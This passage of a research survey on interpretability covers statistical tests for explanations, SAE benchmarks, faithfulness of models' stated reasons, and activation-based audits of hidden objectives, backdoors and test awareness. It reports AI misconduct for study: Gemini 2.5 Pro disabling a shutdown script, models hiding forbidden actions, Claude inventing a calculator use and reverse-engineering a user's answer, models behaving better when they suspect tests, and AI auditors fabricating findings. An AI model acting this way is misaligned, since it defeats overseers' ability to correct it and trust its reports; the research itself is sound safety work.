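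Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour might be good enough without being unique. But if an engineer tries to stop an unwanted behaviour by disabling neuron A, because the circuit included only A, the behaviour will continue.

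### Testing an explanation against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some were bound to come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers make similar mistakes with neural networks and should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The proposed test works like this:

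1. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and gives the resulting explanation a score T, such as its accuracy in predicting interventions.
2. The researcher makes B randomised versions of the network, applies the same method to each and scores the results.
3. The researcher calculates how often chance does at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score T or higher) / (B + 1).

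If none of 20 random versions reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 versions can be enough to meet the conventional threshold of 0.05. If none of 100 does, p is about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to *probes*, simple classifiers or regressions trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

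These results are compatible with BERT representing sentiment and grammar. Much of the information is already in the words, and probes can still recover it after the words pass through random layers. The comparison with random networks measures what training added. In a third experiment, probes estimated the location of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. With trained layers it was clearly higher than that, so the model had learned to preserve or improve the information.

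A network with entirely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. Researchers can make a harder one by randomising only some layers, rotating the activations or using a partly trained version of the model. Each baseline tests something different, so the paper recommends that researchers state which one they used. Exploratory work doesn't need this comparison, because its purpose is to produce ideas for later testing.

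Beating chance also doesn't make an explanation unique. In the example with A and B, both one-neuron circuits would easily beat random networks. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, not just the one the method found. Nobody can list them all for a language model, but researchers can rerun a method with different data, starting values and types of ablation and report how much the circuit changes.

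### Tests with known answers and simple rivals

Artificial data allows a more direct test because researchers know which features the SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions chosen from a list of 3,200. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one found only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, every kind explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

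A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The test was hard, with 20 active features in a vector of only 100 numbers, whereas the Gemma SAEs used about 160 features for a vector of 2,304. But the success of TopK in the first setting shows that the right features could be found. The rare features matter most for safety work, since unusual behaviour may depend on concepts that seldom occur in training data.

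The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on real language models and on a small model with a known circuit. One part scores circuit-finding methods by measuring the faithfulness of their circuits at many sizes and taking the area under the curve, so the score doesn't depend on a single favorable size. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP, which they used to find their neuron circuits, was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

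The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers check the suspected part of the activation by swapping it between prompts, as in activation patching. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find directions that make these swaps succeed.

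That method has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. It may also find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. Critics showed that an intervention can activate an otherwise dormant pathway, and the method's defenders replied that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour.

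AxBench, which Stanford researchers released in January 2025, tested SAEs against much simpler methods on two versions of Gemma 2. The first task was to detect a concept in a text. SAE features scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.94. The second task was to steer the model towards a concept while keeping its answers fluent and relevant. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE features scored about 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89.

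Later work showed that the choice of features explains part of the poor steering result. AxBench selected features by their labels, which usually describe what activates a feature rather than how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both properties and found that few features scored high on both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better, making it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) also covers more than the texts that activate a feature, including its connections with later parts of the network.

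Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in March 2025. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, then tested them on types of request absent from the training data, including jailbreaks. A linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect. The best single SAE feature did much worse, and a combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap.

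None of these comparisons directly measures whether features are faithful. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE learns without labels and has to reconstruct the whole activation. A prompt can also steer a model well without explaining anything about it. But if SAE features were the model's own units for concepts such as harmful intent, they should have competed better with directions that researchers can find in minutes.

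### How the two largest teams responded

Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and tries the simplest methods on it first.

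Nanda and colleagues regret measuring progress in their 2024 work on SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. They could reduce the error but could not tell what a given error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They still consider SAEs a powerful tool for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or features for whether a model knows about a person. They think researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better by collecting examples of it.

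In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers investigated this without needing to look inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Some readers thought this approach gave up too much. One commenter on the post argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs come from curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want part of the field to keep doing purely curiosity-driven research. They expect such work to attract more than its share of researchers, because many find it most appealing. They also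 don't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could succeed with more time and investment, and they don't want it to stop.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team was concentrating on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey presented the change as a response to these needs rather than to a failure of dictionaries. Anthropic's researchers were still developing new dictionaries in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*.

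Cammarata, who belongs to neither team, makes the strongest current case for full reverse engineering. Cammarata argues that because most neurons have one main function, researchers can examine the network itself and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Cammarata claims to mostly understand the improved version of InceptionV1, and reports similar findings about neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

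Studying neurons directly would avoid reconstruction error, absorption and unfaithful transcoders, since all three come from the second network. But researchers would still have to choose between circuits. Méloux and colleagues examined the XOR networks, which had at most ten hidden neurons each, without a dictionary, and most of the networks still allowed hundreds or thousands of explanations.

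## Can attributions reveal reasons that a model does not state?

A language model can also generate an explanation of its answer, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. These *stated reasons* are easier to read than a heat map or a list of neurons. But the model generates them like any other text, so they may not describe how it reached the answer. A separately computed attribution can serve as a check, because it may reveal an influence on the answer that the stated reasons omit.

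A simpler check is to add something to the prompt that may sway the model, then see whether its explanation mentions it. For example, a researcher asks "3! equals what? (A) 3 or (B) 6?" and adds that someone has suggested (A). If the model switches to (A) and its explanation never mentions the suggestion, the explanation has left out a cause. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath point out in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that such tests detect only influences that researchers chose in advance. By contrast, an attribution covers every word of the prompt.

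### Comparing the answer with the explanation

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank introduced *CC-SHAP*, which tests whether the words that drive a model's answer also drive its explanation. It computes the Shapley value of each prompt word for the answer, does the same for the explanation (averaging over the explanation's tokens), and compares the two lists:

CC-SHAP = cosine similarity of φ(answer) and φ(explanation).

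Suppose the words "sails", "windy" and "calm" have attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer. If their attributions for the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the consistency score is 0.98. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the explanation relies mostly on "calm" and the score is 0.46. Parcalabescu and Frank later applied the measure to vision-language models and found that most were less consistent than text-only models.

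CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, and the original study used only 100 test examples. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced the Shapley values with two faster methods, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. This let them compare more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations, using two Llama 3 models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They also preferred rank correlation to cosine similarity because it separated good explanations from bad ones more clearly. In the example about sails, the explanation that relies on "calm" has a rank correlation of −1 because it ranks the three words in the opposite order.

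For each question, the model wrote five explanations of the same answer. The table gives rank correlations for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, which tests common sense, and ARC-Easy, which tests school science.

| Questions | Attribution method | Worst of five | Average | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ECQA | Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ARC-Easy | LIME | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
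| ARC-Easy | Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The choice of attribution method affected the results more than the choice of explanation. The model's explanations seem only weakly related to its answers when measured with LIME, but moderately related when measured with Integrated Gradients. The two methods also ranked the explanations differently. Their top explanation was the same about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree as much on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

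The consistency of an explanation was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so a user can't treat a consistent explanation as a sign of a correct answer.

### Training models to explain themselves consistently

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair contained the most and least consistent of the five explanations. On ECQA, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.18 to 0.21 with LIME, and accuracy fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on the most consistent explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.11.

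The gains carried over to other sets of questions but mostly not to other attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues computed cosine similarity from the same LIME attributions, so its improvement is weak evidence for their claim that the training did not simply exploit quirks of LIME. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, the correlation for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

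Other methods use the attribution while the model writes the explanation. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues extract the input words that mattered most for the answer and pass them through a graph neural network that guides the text. Faithful Serum, presented at ACL in 2026, steers explanations with token heat maps. With either method, if the attribution picks out the wrong words, the model will write a fluent explanation based on them.

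### Consistent but still unfaithful

Parcalabescu and Frank argued that most tests of this kind, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. An explanation can draw on the right words and still give the wrong reason. In one of Admoni and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.2 3B answered "windy" to a question about sailing, mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". Its most consistent explanation, that wind fills the sails, relied on the same words. But the model may have picked "windy" only because "sails" and "windy" often occur together in its training data, and the explanation would then score just as high.

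A low score is equally ambiguous. An explanation can be 400 tokens long, and many of those tokens depend on grammar or on what the model has just written, so the explanation's attributions could differ from those of a one-word answer even if every statement in it were true.

Nguyen and colleagues object that comparing attributions ignores what the explanation says. A sentence denying that "sails" mattered would also depend heavily on the word "sails". They propose a test called *self-consistent sufficiency*, which uses the text itself:

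1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. Given the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have led to the same one.
3. The model answers these new inputs, and the researchers compare the answers with the original.

If an explanation of a model's decision is sufficient, the model should make the same decision in other cases that fit the explanation. Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud, and the explanation is that the amount was high and the shop was far from the customer's home. If the model then approves other large, distant payments, something else must have contributed to the original decision.

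The result depends on which inputs the researchers use. For example, the model might flag every large, distant payment by customers who never travel but approve many such payments by frequent travellers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever inputs with the same explanation can lead to different outputs. They let the model choose the alternative inputs, which should favour it, but its explanations were still insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did no better.

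The models' hidden states contained information about whether an explanation would pass, so researchers may be able to spot some inadequate explanations from activations, without generating and testing new inputs each time.

### Does the explanation name the right words?

A more direct comparison is to ask the model which words mattered and test its list in the same way as an attribution. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) did this for two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying medical biographies. The models' own lists were generally less faithful than those from attribution methods such as gradient × input, but closer to the words that human annotators had marked. This was true before and after fine-tuning. Part of the result may be because some of the models classified poorly or gave nearly every text the same label,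 and no list of words can explain a label well when it hardly changes with the text.

Stronger models may be better at naming the text they relied on, since DeepSeek-V3's own rankings nearly matched MExGen's on news articles.

Some studies use a separate, simpler model to pick out the words that should have mattered. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained linear classifiers on film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. The classifiers' weights show which words support a label and which count against it. Patil then checked how many of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanations. The explanations contained more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones when DeepSeek-R1's answer was right than when it was wrong.

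Some of this difference may arise because Patil defined supporting and contradicting words relative to the classifier's label. If the classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, the words that favour DeepSeek-R1's answer count as contradicting, and any explanation for that answer will mention them. The supporting words also had little influence on the model. Removing them from news articles left its accuracy at 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Patil acknowledges that the study compares explanations with outside evidence, not with the model's own reasoning.

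### Real and invented arithmetic

Attribution graphs can test a single written step because they trace the internal features that produced it. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used them to examine calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out. Each problem required the model to multiply a number by 5 and round the result down.

When the number was the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the root was 0.8 and reached the correct answer, 4. In the graph, features for the square root of 64 led to the 0.8, so the model had done the calculation it described.

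When the number was the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute without a tool, it wrote that it had used a calculator. This was false, because it had no calculator. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but error terms accounted for more of this graph than of the graphs in the other cases, so the transcoder may have missed some computation.

The researchers then gave the model the same cosine problem but added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, getting 0.8 from the 4 in the user's message and the 5 it was about to multiply by. The real cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

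The steps in the square-root problem and in the problem with the hint look equally sound, and both contain the number 0.8. An attribution to the words of the prompt could have shown that the user's hint of 4 mattered, but not that the model divided 4 by 5 to invent the missing step.

A stated reason can also describe a valid method that the model did not use. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It presumably learned this explanation from people's written descriptions of the school method, but developed a different method while learning to predict sums.

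These cases show that the steps a model states can differ from the steps it actually used, but there are too few of them to tell how often this happens. Checking more cases is slow. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's short account of the research, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

### When the reasoning is not written down

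Comparing stated reasons with attributions requires the model to state some reasons, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In Lindsey's account of the Anthropic team's priorities, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When such a model misbehaves, what it wrote may not show why.

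Interest in reading activations has grown in large part because they might reveal reasons that a model does not state. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into a few paragraphs of text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language without giving a reason. In one conversation, the idea that the user's first language was really Russian recurred in the descriptions of the activations. The prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to have been the trigger, because the idea appeared before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

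Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the descriptions for names of languages in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the name of the eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model switched to it. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from small clues and reply in it.

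The descriptions can contain invented details, so alone they would have justified only a guess. The training data is strong independent support because it exists whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be the most direct test of whether those pairs caused the behaviour.

The same researchers found signs that a model was thinking about how its answers would be graded. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions mentioned grading in training transcripts where the model had written nothing about it. In a simplified experiment with Opus 4.6, they edited a description of this kind and used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the rabbit couplet. This changed which responses the model treated as likely to earn a reward, so the edited part of the description corresponded to something the model used.

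### Suspecting a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it, since the model may behave better than it would in real use. Reading the model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions it writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unwritten suspicion in the descriptions of activations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they checked whether their measure varied as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in evaluations than in real conversations with users, and less often after the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic.

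These comparisons do not rule out the possibility that the inference comes from the network that writes the descriptions, which is a trained copy of the model under study. If an activation encodes that a scenario is far-fetched, the copy might infer that the scenario is a test even if the original model did not. More realistic prompts would reduce the signal whether the original or the copy made the inference.

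The Jacobian lens provides a different kind of evidence by listing words that an activation disposes the model to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment tests. When the researchers ablated the corresponding vectors, the model in some cases showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before.

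The ablation tests whether the recognition affected the model's behaviour, which a description can't do. The result also suggests that the original test made the model look safer than it was. However, the ablation may have disrupted whatever normally keeps the model from causing harm, so the result is convincing only to the extent that ablating unrelated words of similar strength leaves the behaviour unchanged.

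In the same tests, the lens listed "leverage" and "manipulation" while the model was working out a strategy, and "panic" at other points, even when nothing similar appeared in the model's output. The lens also flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection (text planted to give the model hidden instructions). A monitor could use such words to choose which conversations to review more closely. They are weaker as proof of intent, since "manipulation" might also appear in the lens when a model reads about manipulation or decides against it.

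### Models with a planted secret

Audits of ordinary models have no known correct answer to check findings against. Researchers therefore train models to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers can then count how often a tool succeeds, and a plausible but wrong explanation counts as a failure. The model is also trained not to admit the behaviour, so asking it for its reasons should not be enough.

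In Anthropic's *Auditing Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training. One supposed bias was a liking for recipes with chocolate. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied vaguely that it added depth of flavour. This was a passable reason, but it left out the model's objective of exploiting these biases. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

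Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to AI agents. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations were better at finding the root cause of its misbehaviour than agents that had other tools. The agents with descriptions could succeed even though neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the data that produced the misbehaviour. Earlier automated auditors had depended on that data. This matters for outside auditors, who may receive a model without the data behind it.

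The Jacobian lens gave matching evidence. It listed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what each model had learned, so they could easily notice fitting words in a long list. A blind audit, like the one with the agents, is a harder test.

Another experiment with the lens tested whether the words it shows affect behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its lens. When the researchers ablated these words' vectors, most of the improvement disappeared. This suggests that, at least for this trained disposition, what the lens showed helped to produce the behaviour.

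Shone and Dunlap searched for planted behaviours with neurons in November 2026. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so they could compare each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

- A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.
- In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
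- In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers.

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and could work from the weights alone. Working from the weights is especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. It also helps with subliminal learning, where reading the training data would reveal nothing. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so an auditor can use descriptions of the original neurons.

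Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden. A model with hidden knowledge answers as though it doesn't know, which misleads anyone who judges it only by its answers.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

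Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that were not planted, because planting a behaviour can make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, the difference between their activations pointed to the topic. Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the training data. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the topic much better than agents that could only chat with the models.

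A behaviour that emerges from ordinary training probably leaves a less distinct trace, since the data covers thousands of topics. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data greatly weakened the traces, which supports this explanation and also offers a way to make test models more realistic. A new commercial model may also have no earlier version that differs only in the behaviour of interest, so an auditor who compares its neurons with those of an earlier version will find many unrelated changes.

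Developers can also make planted behaviours harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench's finding that the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail against models hardened to resist them. This shows that a tool's success rate depends on how hard the planted behaviour is to find. It doesn't show that methods based on activations would also fail, because the systems tested mostly question a model and watch what it does.

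Real audits also differ in that the model may have no hidden motive. An auditor that always reports one would do well on a set of models that all have one. When Rosu and Wang trained AI auditors with simple rewards, some learned to make up alarming findings and others claimed conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include normal models to keep false alarms rare. With normal models in half the training batch, the best auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. It also beat the much larger Opus 4.6 on audit quality, by 72.7 to 68.0. These auditors only talked to the models they audited, but attribution tools also need normal models as a control, particularly tools that return fluent text about any activation.

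The investigation of language switching in Opus 4.6 is the best example here of a successful investigation of a behaviour that nobody planted. The model was visibly answering in the wrong language, so the investigators knew which conversations to examine, and the cause turned out to be a recognisable fault in the training data. An investigation of a hidden motive might lack these advantages.
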